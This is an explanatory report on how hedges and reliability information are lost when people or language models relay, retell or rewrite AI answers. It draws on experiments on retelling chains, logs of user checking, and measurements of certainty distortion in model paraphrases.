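# Designing AI Outputs So That People Who Pass Them On Unchecked Convey Accurate Confidence

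## What relaying AI text involves and what accurate confidence means

People often pass on a chatbot's answers by copying them into emails and reports, repeating them to colleagues, or giving them to another AI model to shorten. Suppose a shop employee asks a chatbot whether a customer's warranty covers water damage. The chatbot replies, "The standard warranty covers water damage. I haven't seen the current terms, though, so this may be out of date." The employee copies only the first sentence into an email to the customer, who takes it as fact because the chatbot's warning was left out.

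Passing on AI text is called relay. The employee is the intermediary, and the customer is the final reader, who never saw the chatbot's original answer. Reliability information went missing along the way. This is anything in a message that helps a reader judge how far to trust its claim: a source, a reason for doubt, or a hedge (a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "probably"). The design problem is to write the original answer so that the final reader is about as sure as the facts warrant, even when the intermediary checks nothing.

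Office workers already complain about colleagues who pass on AI text unchecked. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they consider good and bad practice when colleagues send them AI-supported work. The most common answer, from 630 people (63.6%), was that the sender should read and verify the work first. One respondent criticized colleagues who paste an unchecked answer into an email to a customer. Another described polished drafts whose confident tone hides that nobody has checked the details. We can't tell from these expectations and complaints how often people pass on unchecked AI text.

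In Britain, Microsoft's Copilot invented a football match between West Ham United and Maccabi Tel Aviv. Firstpost reports that the match appeared in a West Midlands Police report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, and that the chief constable at first believed the error had come from Google. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the claim helped justify a ban on Maccabi supporters at a Europa League game. Lawyers have made the same kind of mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned attorneys for filing precedents invented by AI.

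### Four links between the model and the final reader

Whether the final reader's confidence is accurate depends on four things:

1. how often the model is right;
2. how sure its text sounds (its expressed confidence);
3. what the intermediary passes on;
4. what the final reader believes.

In the warranty example, the first two links may have held, since the chatbot was unsure and said so, but the third failed. Research on uncertainty in language models has concentrated on the earlier part of the chain. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate four activities that people often treat as one: estimating uncertainty, correcting that estimate against outcomes, making it understandable to a person, and carrying it across each later handover. They argue that earlier surveys cover the production of uncertainty signals well but are not organized around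 the handovers. They also point out that later human oversight cannot restore a signal that one software component failed to pass to the next. Similarly, the customer cannot recover a sentence that the employee left out.

Reducing an AI tool's errors does not guarantee that people who relay its text will convey accurate confidence. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes tools that may make fewer errors but state the remaining ones in polished, very confident language. The article does not measure the change in wording, so it is better read as a warning than as a finding. The concern is still plausible, because intermediaries have less reason to look for errors if they become rarer and harder to spot.

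There is firmer evidence that a well-placed hedge changes what a reader does. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong answers when those answers had no hedge and 34% when they did. Acceptance of right answers, which stayed unhedged, hardly changed. Someone who deletes such a hedge before passing the answer on probably raises acceptance again, although the experiment did not test this. The experimenters also knew which answers were wrong and hedged exactly those, an advantage no real product has. When the system chose where to hedge, acceptance of the wrong answers it flagged fell by less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

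The final reader also reacts to things other than hedges. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers decided how much money to entrust to the author of a paragraph. They entrusted more to authors who had used AI assistance, and the effect was strongest where the AI had altered the author's own paragraph most. A relayed answer may gain trust in a similar way, since it is fluent and arrives under the name of someone the reader knows.

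Intermediaries sometimes make a text sound less sure. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalized, using 62,811 pairs of note sections. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained a hedge where the draft had none, and 3,135 lost all their hedging. The most frequent single swap replaced "likely" with "possibly". The list of hedges behind these counts includes "or" and "if", so some of the changes have little to do with doubt, but the overall shift was toward more uncertainty. These clinicians had met the patient and had to sign the record they were reviewing, whereas the shop employee had no such knowledge or obligation.

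### Pasting, retelling and rewriting by a model

The third link covers three quite different activities, and each puts different signals at risk.

Pasting keeps the exact words inside the selection and loses everything outside it. A hedge within the copied sentence survives unless the intermediary edits it out. A reservation in the next paragraph may be lost, and so may a disclaimer, which is a general warning about the whole answer. On-screen signals, such as a colored highlight or a panel of sources, may also be lost, as may the user's question, which may have contained an assumption that limits the answer. How much people select therefore matters. In a trip-planning task in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants who relied too heavily on a chatbot usually copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often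 taking an entire paragraph each time. Participants who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. If careless intermediaries tend to copy whole paragraphs, a hedge in the same paragraph as its claim has a fair chance of reaching the final reader. This is an inference from one task, in which participants were not writing to anyone.

Someone who retells an AI's answer reads it and later says or writes it in their own words, so any of the original wording may change or be lost. They tend to pass on the answer's doubt if they understood it as part of the answer and thought it worth repeating. An exact phrase such as "about 70% likely" may become "probably" or disappear. A retelling may also omit any mention of reliability, and researchers can measure this by counting the retellings that mention it.

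An intermediary may ask an AI system to summarize, translate or polish the text before passing it on. They may not notice changes in wording, because the result reads smoothly and seems to mean the same thing. If a rewrite that was meant to keep the meaning changes the expressed confidence, that change is a certainty distortion. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed texts through repeated rewriting by models and found that places, organizations and key figures persisted while hedges, quotations and qualifiers were quickly lost. The texts shrank from 195 words to about 50, so much of the loss came from shortening. A single light edit should do less damage than a chain of rewrites.

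Losing the doubt also makes errors harder for the next recipient to find, at least when that recipient is software. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) compares several ways for one AI component to pass an answer to another. It scores each by how well the uncertainty behind the answer can be recovered downstream, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The answer alone scored 0.62. Adding a numerical uncertainty score raised this to 0.67, and adding a description of the uncertainty in words raised it to 0.79. People may weigh such descriptions differently than software does.

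AI text is often relayed in more than one way. For example, an analyst pastes an answer into a report, a model condenses the report into a summary, and a manager repeats the summary in a meeting.

### Calibration for the final reader

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Researchers usually apply calibration to a model's own confidence, which concerns the first two links. For relayed text, the final reader's confidence is what counts. Of all the claims that reader holds with confidence c, a share c should be true.

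The calibration error measures how far a reader is from this ideal. Sort the claims into groups by the reader's confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (n_c / N) × |a_c − c|

Here n_c is the number of claims held with confidence c, a_c is the share of them that are true, and N is the total number of claims.

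An invented example shows how relaying changes this quantity. A model makes 100 claims. It states 70 flatly, of which 67 are right, and hedges the other 30, of which 18 are right. An intermediary passes on all 100 claims without checking any, but drops 20 of the 30 hedges. Of the 20 claims that lose their hedge, 12 are right.

| | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, in the model's answer | 70 | 67 | 96% |
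| Hedged, in the model's answer | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Flat, after relay | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Hedged, after relay | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Suppose the final reader has learned how this model writes, and so gives flat claims 96% confidence and hedged claims 60%. If she read the original answer, her calibration error would be essentially zero. After relay, she still gives the flat claims 96%, but only 88% of them are true. That gap of about 8 points applies to 90 of the 100 claims, so her calibration error is about 7 points. The model's accuracy is unchanged, with 85 of the 100 claims right.

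The reader cannot see these changes, because the 20 altered claims look just like the 70 that were unhedged in the original answer. In that answer, 12 of the 15 wrong claims carried a hedge. After relay only 4 do, so a reader who checks only the hedged claims will miss the other 11.

Dropping hedges is harmful here because nobody checked the claims. If the intermediary had looked up all 30 hedged claims and removed the hedge from only the 18 that proved right, the text's more confident tone would be justified, because 85 of its 88 unhedged claims (97%) would be right.

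Good calibration is also not enough. A reader who knew the intermediary's habits could lower her confidence in every flat claim to 88%, and her calibration error would return to zero. But she would then trust the model's solid claims too little and the ones stripped of their hedges too much. She could even give all 100 claims 85% confidence and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones to check. A useful answer has to preserve the distinction between firm and doubtful claims when it is relayed, as well as get the average right.

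### How often people question AI answers

How much this matters depends on how many intermediaries check. The largest body of evidence on how often users visibly question AI answers comes from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026). It covers 489,283 exchanges, each an AI answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one whose users had opted in to research. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. Of those replies, 28.7% either checked the answer (for example, by asking for a source or for confirmation) or challenged it, and the rest went ahead without doing either.

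How often people questioned answers varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the most skeptical tenth questioned roughly 71% of answers or more. These highly skeptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that opened with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. This is a concern for relay because writing tasks presumably produce much of the text that people send to others. After adjusting for topic, model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that visible checking, relative to accepting, was only about 10% more likely after an answer that expressed uncertainty. Designers should therefore not count on a hedge to make the person relaying an answer resolve the doubt.

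The answers often gave users little to check. An outside authority was invoked in 31.9% of them, with phrases like "research suggests", while 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a human reviewer judged only about two-thirds of a small sample of the detected phrases to be genuine. Even with that correction, answers that appeal to authority outnumber those with addresses by about 16 to 1. An appeal to authority is ordinary text, so it is easy to copy, and it can make a claim sound better supported without giving the final reader a source to check.

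These logs end in 2025 (July for one collection and October for the other), so they predate the current generation of models. They do not record clicks on sources or checks made elsewhere, so a user who searched the web and came back satisfied counts as having accepted the answer. The exported conversations also omit some sources that users may have seen on screen. Biswas and Lin could study only answers that received a reply, so their data leave out people who relay an answer by copying it into an email and then close the chat.

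Surveys capture some of the checking that logs miss, and they suggest that people check more often than logs show. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative US sample in May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some check only when a result looks suspicious, so they would miss a plausible error. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, but only 47.7% said the same of work-related output. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people often search online or open the chatbot's sources, but not consistently. People probably overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. Even taken at face value, their answers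 imply that intermediaries pass on a large amount of AI text unchecked.

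## How people lose a claim's reliability when they pass it on

People who retell something they have heard usually keep the claim but leave out how reliable it is. The best evidence comes from *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), which reports online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The experiments measured what people believed after hearing information second-hand. The participants relayed economic forecasts that the researchers had written, so applying the results to chatbot answers takes some inference.

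### The retelling experiment

The researchers wrote forecasts on two topics, house prices in a US city and the revenue of a US retailer, and had actors record them. Each forecast lasted 60 to 90 seconds. The recordings did not name the city (New York) or the retailer (Walmart), so participants could not look anything up and had little prior opinion to rely on.

Each forecast varied in its level, which was whether it predicted that growth would speed up or slow down, and in its reliability, which was how far a listener should trust it. In some recordings, the more and less reliable versions differed only in words such as "definitely" or "possibly" and in the speaker's stated confidence. In others, the less reliable speaker also stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no relevant credentials, while the more reliable speaker was fluent and cited respectable sources. Both kinds of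 recording gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them.

The 540 intermediaries each heard two forecasts in a row, one on each topic, and then recorded a voice message about each. One in ten could win $20 for being faithful to the original, and their chance of winning was higher the closer their message came to shifting listeners' beliefs by as much as the original did. The instructions told them to pass on anything that would affect how people change their beliefs.

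Another 1,510 people then listened to either an original forecast or a retelling, and knew which they were hearing. They estimated what the forecaster had predicted and how likely the forecast was to be roughly right. They also gave their own expectations for house prices or revenue before and after listening.

To measure the loss, Graeber and colleagues compared how well the two groups of listeners could tell the versions apart. For example, if people who hear the originals rate strong forecasts 30 points more reliable than weak ones, and people who hear retellings rate them only 15 points more reliable, then retelling has destroyed half of the reliability information. The same calculation works for the level.

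### What listeners learned from the retellings

Two human coders and a language model separately read transcripts of the retellings. Depending on the coder, 87% to 95% of the retellings included the prediction, but only 30% to 45% gave any sign of its reliability, even a "might". The retellings were about half as long as the originals, but lack of space doesn't explain the omission. Among retellings of 200 to 300 words, which is longer than the originals, all three coders agreed that reliability was present in only 20%. People who talked longer mostly gave more of the arguments behind the prediction.

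The listeners' beliefs show the same pattern. Retelling destroyed 34% of the information about level and 91% of the information about reliability. Retellings that left out reliability entirely account for only 30% to 50% of the gap between these losses. The rest arose because retellings that kept one sign of reliability often dropped several others. Someone who passes on one hedge out of four may therefore still give the final listener the wrong impression.

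Retelling made weak forecasts more credible and strong forecasts less credible by about the same amount, so average credibility did not change. Listeners who heard the original forecasts shifted their expectations about twice as far after a strong forecast as after a weak one, while those who heard retellings shifted about equally after either. Retelling roughly halved the influence of strong forecasts. The influence of weak forecasts stayed about the same, because listeners trusted them more but came away with a less pronounced version of the prediction.

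Once people drop some of the hedges in an AI's output as they pass it on, recipients can't tell whether a claim without a hedge was well supported or lost its hedge along the way. Well-supported claims therefore need to state their support, as in "the current warranty terms list water damage as covered", and designers need to make sure that this support gets passed on as well as the doubts.

Stating confidence as a number did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, the forecasters predicted a change of 8% or 10% and said they were either more than 90% or only 10% confident. About half of the retellings now mentioned reliability, but only 25% of intermediaries repeated the confidence number, while 45% repeated the predicted change. The loss of level information fell to 13%, while the loss of reliability information hardly changed, at 89%. The reliability loss stayed high partly because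 the numbers made reliability much clearer to people who heard the originals, so there was more to lose. These listeners saw a gap of 44 points between strong and weak forecasts, compared with 30 points when the forecasts used only words.

When Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) revised the paper under the same title, they estimated that the loss of reliability was more than twice the loss of the claim itself, and reported that retelling made listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient. In *Transmission* (2026), an experiment registered by the same team, listeners divide $100 among three investments whose payoffs depend on whether a company's earnings come in above, below or close to expectations. A listener who can't tell a confident forecast from a guess would have no reason to bet more on the confident one.

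### Why intermediaries leave reliability out

The intermediaries seem to have thought reliability mattered almost as much as level. When the researchers asked some of them afterwards how much each kind of information would raise their chance of a bonus, the average answers were 71% for level and 68% for reliability. In another group, 64% admitted leaving reliability out.

Graeber and colleagues then changed how they paid intermediaries, offering a new group of 501 a bonus if evaluators judged that their messages conveyed the original well. Half of the group learned that evaluators would score level and reliability separately and weight them equally. Even in this half, 65% of the reliability information was lost in retelling, compared with 40% of the level information.

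Difficulty doesn't explain the loss either. The researchers let 97 people choose whether to be paid for conveying the level or the reliability, and 62% chose reliability. On average, participants rated reliability slightly easier to convey than level, both before and after recording. Nearly everyone successfully conveyed the one they chose.

The intermediaries had not forgotten the forecasts either. When asked about them directly, several minutes after hearing them and after recording their own messages, they could tell strong forecasts from weak ones as well as listeners who had only just heard the originals.

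The remaining explanation is that reliability did not come to mind while the intermediaries were speaking. To test this, the researchers kept the equal payment for level and reliability and added reminders for 244 new intermediaries. Before each recording, they had to tick both items on a list of what they needed to convey. The recording page then showed the instruction again in large red type. Nearly 80% of their retellings mentioned reliability.

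| Version of the experiment | Retellings that mention reliability | Level information lost | Reliability information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30–45% | 34% | 91% |
| Forecasts with numbers | about 50% | 13% | 89% |
| Payment for conveying the content (both halves) | 30–40% | 34% | 70% |
| Equal payment and an on-screen reminder | nearly 80% | 53% | 39% |

The reminder removed the extra loss of reliability, but it increased the loss of level information from 40% with equal payment alone to 53%, possibly because intermediaries talked about reliability in place of some of the forecast.

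The reminder also helped weak forecasts more than strong ones. Listeners judged the retold weak forecasts about as accurately as the originals, but they still underrated the strong ones. Graeber and colleagues suggest that signs of weakness may be easier to pass on once people think of them, or that the reminder made every retelling sound somewhat less reliable. Either way, a product that reminds users to "mention any uncertainty" may do little to help them convey how reliable its best-supported claims are.

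### Rare cues and generic wording

Graeber and colleagues draw on memory research to offer two possible reasons why a claim's reliability comes to mind less readily than the claim itself. People tend to recall what a situation prompts them to recall, and they retrieve distinctive memories more easily than ones that resemble many others.

To see how often conversation prompts people to think about reliability, researchers used a language model to label about 800,000 lines of recorded everyday UK conversation from the British National Corpus. The model identified 70,974 questions, of which only 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Only two of those 102 were among the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand.

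Milder prompts are more common and seem to help. About 26% of the questions contained words of certainty or doubt. The answers to these questions contained a sign of reliability about 38% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions. This could be because some topics lead both the questioner and the answerer to express more doubt, but the retelling experiment found a similar effect when it randomly assigned what people heard. Intermediaries conveyed the reliability of one forecast about 24% of the time, rather than 13%, if the other forecast they had heard, on an unrelated topic, also contained words about reliability. Similarly, cable news commentators' talk of economic uncertainty followed a newspaper-based index of that uncertainty more closely when their channel had used a lot of uncertain language the day before.

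The second reason is that people often express reliability in words that could go with any claim, such as "maybe" or "I'm quite sure". Claims have more distinctive details, as when a forecast about house prices mentions a slowdown in building permits. Graeber and colleagues extracted the claims and the expressions of reliability from the conversations and used software to compare their meanings. The expressions of reliability were about 40% more similar to one another than the claims were. Someone trying to recall how sure a speaker was can therefore confuse that memory with many nearly identical ones.

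The evidence on wording is less direct than the evidence on prompts. The researchers measured how alike the phrases were, but did not test whether people retell a distinctive reason for doubt more often than a generic hedge. They do point out that information about reliability can be vivid, such as the fact that the source was drunk. If the explanation is right, "I haven't seen the current warranty terms" should survive retelling better than "this may be inaccurate", because it is specific to one claim and gives the intermediary something to repeat.

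### Longer chains

A poster by Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler describes an experiment on what happens to probabilities when statements pass along a chain of four people. The 204 participants received statements from official documents, for example that a Russian anti-satellite missile was likely to be operational within three years. Each statement gave its probability in words, as a number, as a range or in some combination of these. The first person in each chain retold the statement to the second, who never saw the original, and so on.

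Messages that used only words were the most likely to change, and purely numerical ones the least. Distortion grew along the chain only for the messages in words. Numbers also led more people to choose to act on a message. Low probabilities (25%) drifted toward the middle by an estimated 16 points, while high ones (75%) showed no clear shift. Unlikely outcomes therefore tended to become fairly even chances, another case of a weak claim gaining credence as people pass it on.

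The result from Salmen and colleagues looks more favorable to numbers than Graeber and colleagues' experiment with numerical forecasts, where only a quarter of intermediaries repeated the confidence figure. The difference may come from the tasks. Salmen and colleagues gave people short statements in which the probability was a large part of the content, while Graeber and colleagues gave them two long forecasts in which the confidence figure was one detail among many. Intermediaries seem to report a number accurately if they pass it on at all.

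Over longer chains, most details disappear and an overall impression remains. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied 15 chains of up to ten people who talked about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain read six media articles for and against it, then discussed it freely with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 separate pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all three distorted.

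The slant of the message lasted better. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the conversations became more negative overall. People who saw triclosan as more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, and those who worried less tended to do the opposite. Listeners then shifted their views toward the slant of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues measured beliefs about danger and did not vary the reliability of the articles, so their result is only indirect evidence about hedges. But it suggests that intermediaries fill gaps in what they remember with their own opinions. A manager who already favors a supplier may remember the praise in an AI's balanced assessment and forget the reservations.

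Claims lose reliability even when people pass them on in writing. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran 14 chains in which each person read a message about nuclear energy or food additives and then wrote one for the next. People dropped, added and distorted statements at every step, and the share of negative statements rose along the chain. At the sixth position, the researchers split each chain in two, so that one person saw only the previous message and the other also saw the original balanced articles. Seeing the articles reduced the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, but it did not make the message significantly less negative, so the impression people had received from the previous person seems to have persisted.

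Similar losses occur in organizations, where written summaries replace conversation. In 2002, US intelligence agencies prepared a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Graeber and colleagues quote a 2014 retrospective by RAND, a US research organization, which concluded that several qualifiers disappeared when the estimate was condensed into an executive summary. As the draft moved up the chain of command, people treated its conclusions as more and more definite. The case shows that trained analysts writing about a matter of war can drop expressions of doubt, much as paid volunteers did when recording voice messages. A single case can't show how much of this came from condensing the text and how much from what people higher up expected or wanted to read.

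A milder example comes from financial advice. The "4% rule" for spending retirement savings began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative. People came to treat the finding as a rule, and he later expressed surprise at how quickly they dropped his warnings when repeating it.

### Clinicians who added doubt

Some intermediaries make a claim sound less certain when they pass it on. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians editing AI-drafted medical notes added hedges more often than they removed them. Of the 6,568 note sections whose hedging changes the researchers could rate for certainty, 52% became less certain and 38% more certain. The overall shift toward doubt appeared in drafts from both AI vendors. Dermatologists' edits shifted notes furthest toward uncertainty, while those of urologists and endocrinologists shifted them,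 on average, toward certainty.

Clinicians give mixed reasons for hedging. In interviews from 2026 that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that AI drafts should be cautious by default. They also described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. Some of the added hedges may therefore reflect real doubt about a diagnosis, and others a wish to avoid blame. Zhou and colleagues did not check the notes against the patients' actual conditions, so we don't know whether the extra hedging made the notes better calibrated.

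The study's main analysis covers only passages that clinicians reworded. Clinicians also deleted 216,199 whole sentences and wrote 165,939 new ones, but the study does not compare the hedges lost in the deleted sentences with those added in the new ones. This analysis would therefore not capture a change like the one in the warranty example, where the employee lost the chatbot's doubt by dropping a whole sentence.

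Even so, the clinicians' behavior fits the memory explanation fairly well. People in their profession routinely ask how sure a diagnosis is, which would bring reliability to mind as they edited.

### How far this applies to AI text

The retelling experiment most closely matches the situation where someone reads a chatbot's answer and later repeats it in a meeting or on the phone. There is little reason to think people remember to mention reliability more often when the source is a machine. Recordings that differed only in wording produced much the same loss, so the results don't depend on signals that only human speakers give, such as stumbling or credentials.

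The size of the loss may well differ when people relay AI text. Graeber and colleagues chose speech partly because it leaves people little time to think, while someone writing an email can pause, reread the answer and notice a hedge. But the participants had a financial incentive to give a faithful account, and most people relaying AI text don't. The experiment also required everyone to pass the forecast on, whereas an office worker may decide that a heavily hedged answer isn't worth repeating.

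Pasting is less like retelling from memory, because a hedge inside the copied sentence is kept even if nobody remembers it. People may still leave out a hedge when they choose what to copy. An intermediary answering a customer's question looks for the claim, and the question doesn't prompt them to include a separate sentence about its reliability. Journalists working from press releases are a closer comparison, since they also select from a written text. When people have a model condense the answer, human memory cannot explain any loss of doubt.

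None of these studies follows an AI's answer from the model, through a person, to a final reader. Zhou and colleagues observed what people did to AI text but tested no readers, while Graeber and colleagues tested listeners but used forecasts written by people. Estimates of how much reliability information AI answers lose from model to final reader therefore depend on combining the findings of these two studies.

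## How language models change certainty when they rewrite text

Someone passing on an AI's answer may first ask a model to "shorten this" or "explain it for a customer". The model often changes how certain the text sounds, even though the person didn't ask it to.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist noted extra empty space behind the patient's breastbone, which chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other diagnoses, might explain. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD outright. The paraphrase kept the observation and the disease name, so someone checking it for invented facts would find none. But it omitted the possibility of other causes, and a clinician relying on it might start treating COPD too early.

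### Measuring certainty distortion

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites that sound either more certain or less certain than their source. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain, 15 sound less certain and 55 sound the same, the rate is 45%, and the model inflates certainty twice as often as it deflates it.

It is hard to judge which of two texts sounds more certain. Older software scored each text separately and missed small differences. For example, one program gave almost identical, near-maximum scores to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead showed both texts to a model, GPT-5.4 mini, without revealing which was the original. It chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The researchers ran every comparison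 twice, swapping the order of the texts, and counted a pair as unchanged if the two runs picked different texts as more certain.

To validate this judge, they had 129 people compare texts from a set of 240 pairs. The annotators often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge therefore predicts readers' average perception of a pair somewhat better than a typical annotator does, but for many pairs readers don't share a clear perception.

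The judge also reports some differences in certainty where there are none. An earlier version reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. Some of the distortion in the results below is probably due to this kind of error.

### Results for single sentences

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

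| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Upward changes per downward change (science / X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
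| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

Distortion rates ranged from 12.5% to 75.3%. Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. On the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama inflated and deflated certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano inflated certainty three times as often as it deflated it, while Llama mostly deflated it.

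Tentative claims changed the most. In the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the sentences more certain. In the most certain quarter, the models made 20% to 50% of the sentences less certain. Like human retelling, rewriting by models therefore tends to bring weak and strong claims closer together, but it also tends to raise certainty overall.

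These rates count every change the judge detected, even slight ones. If only the "clearly" verdicts count, distortion in the news task falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, and four of the five models still inflate certainty more often than they deflate it. A typical distortion is therefore small, such as "appears to be" becoming "is" in a sentence that readers might rate as only slightly more certain. Even a small change can matter if the lost word was the only sign of doubt.

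The lower rates for X-ray text may partly reflect the instructions. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told models to avoid copying phrases, which would lead them to replace even well-chosen hedges. The X-ray paraphrasing prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt told models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues also suggest that models may reuse familiar phrasings for general scientific claims, which they encountered in training, but have no prior information about an individual patient. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

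Human science writers also change certainty. The scientific sentences came from a dataset that pairs findings with published news versions, and the judge found distortion in 23.9% of those pairs, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison is not controlled, because the journalists weren't asked to rewrite a single sentence and may have read the whole paper, spoken to its authors or followed an editor's requirements. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions. Still, the models do not appear to have simply matched the average amount of distortion in science news.

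### Larger models, repeated rewriting and whole documents

Bigger models helped in some cases. In the news task, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was about the same for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) as for GPT-5.4 nano. Unlike nano, GPT-5.4 mostly lowered certainty, making only 15.1% of the findings sound surer and about twice as many sound less sure. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, however, most of its changes still made them sound surer. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since.

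Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly until it had produced five versions. Nearly all the distortion of certainty in scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but in X-ray sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while decreases in certainty hardly grew for any model.

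In one of these chains, a sentence that began "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) changed to say that they "may be present" and finally that they "are present". "Could" and "may" mean nearly the same thing, so someone comparing each version only with the one before might not object until the last. X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so repeated rewriting had more hedges to remove. Belem and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the difference.

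Whole documents showed a similar pattern. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the original and the rewrite. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full X-ray findings, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they had not validated the document version of the judge against human judgments.

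### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Prompt instructions can reduce this distortion, but they did not eliminate it when Belem and colleagues tested them on the scientific tasks. They added instructions one at a time to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three in place, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced both upward and downward changes in certainty, but the two directions became roughly balanced only after the third was added.

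Even if a model adds certainty about as often as it removes it across hundreds of rewrites, someone who reads only one of them can still be misled. Suppose a model with this prompt rewrites a ten-sentence answer. At a 40% distortion rate, it would change the certainty of about four sentences, perhaps making two more certain and two less. The answer's average confidence might be right, but if it now says flatly that a warranty covers water damage, an extra "probably" in the sentence about delivery times doesn't correct that.

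The instruction is still worth including, since it is easy to add and removes most of the upward bias. Protecting a particular claim requires comparing the rewrite with its source. Belem and colleagues suggest using a second model to reject any rewrite whose certainty has shifted, but they did not test this. The intermediary can also make the comparison, since they have both versions, but few people using a model to save time are likely to check every hedge.

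### Summaries that widen a claim

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim too much if it makes the claim apply more broadly. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping the limits on who or what it covers, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about a treatment in general;
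- moving from the past tense ("was associated with") to the present ("is associated with"), which extends a result beyond the people studied;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks, among young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as showing that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo. These details are also reliability information, because readers need them to judge how broadly the result applies.

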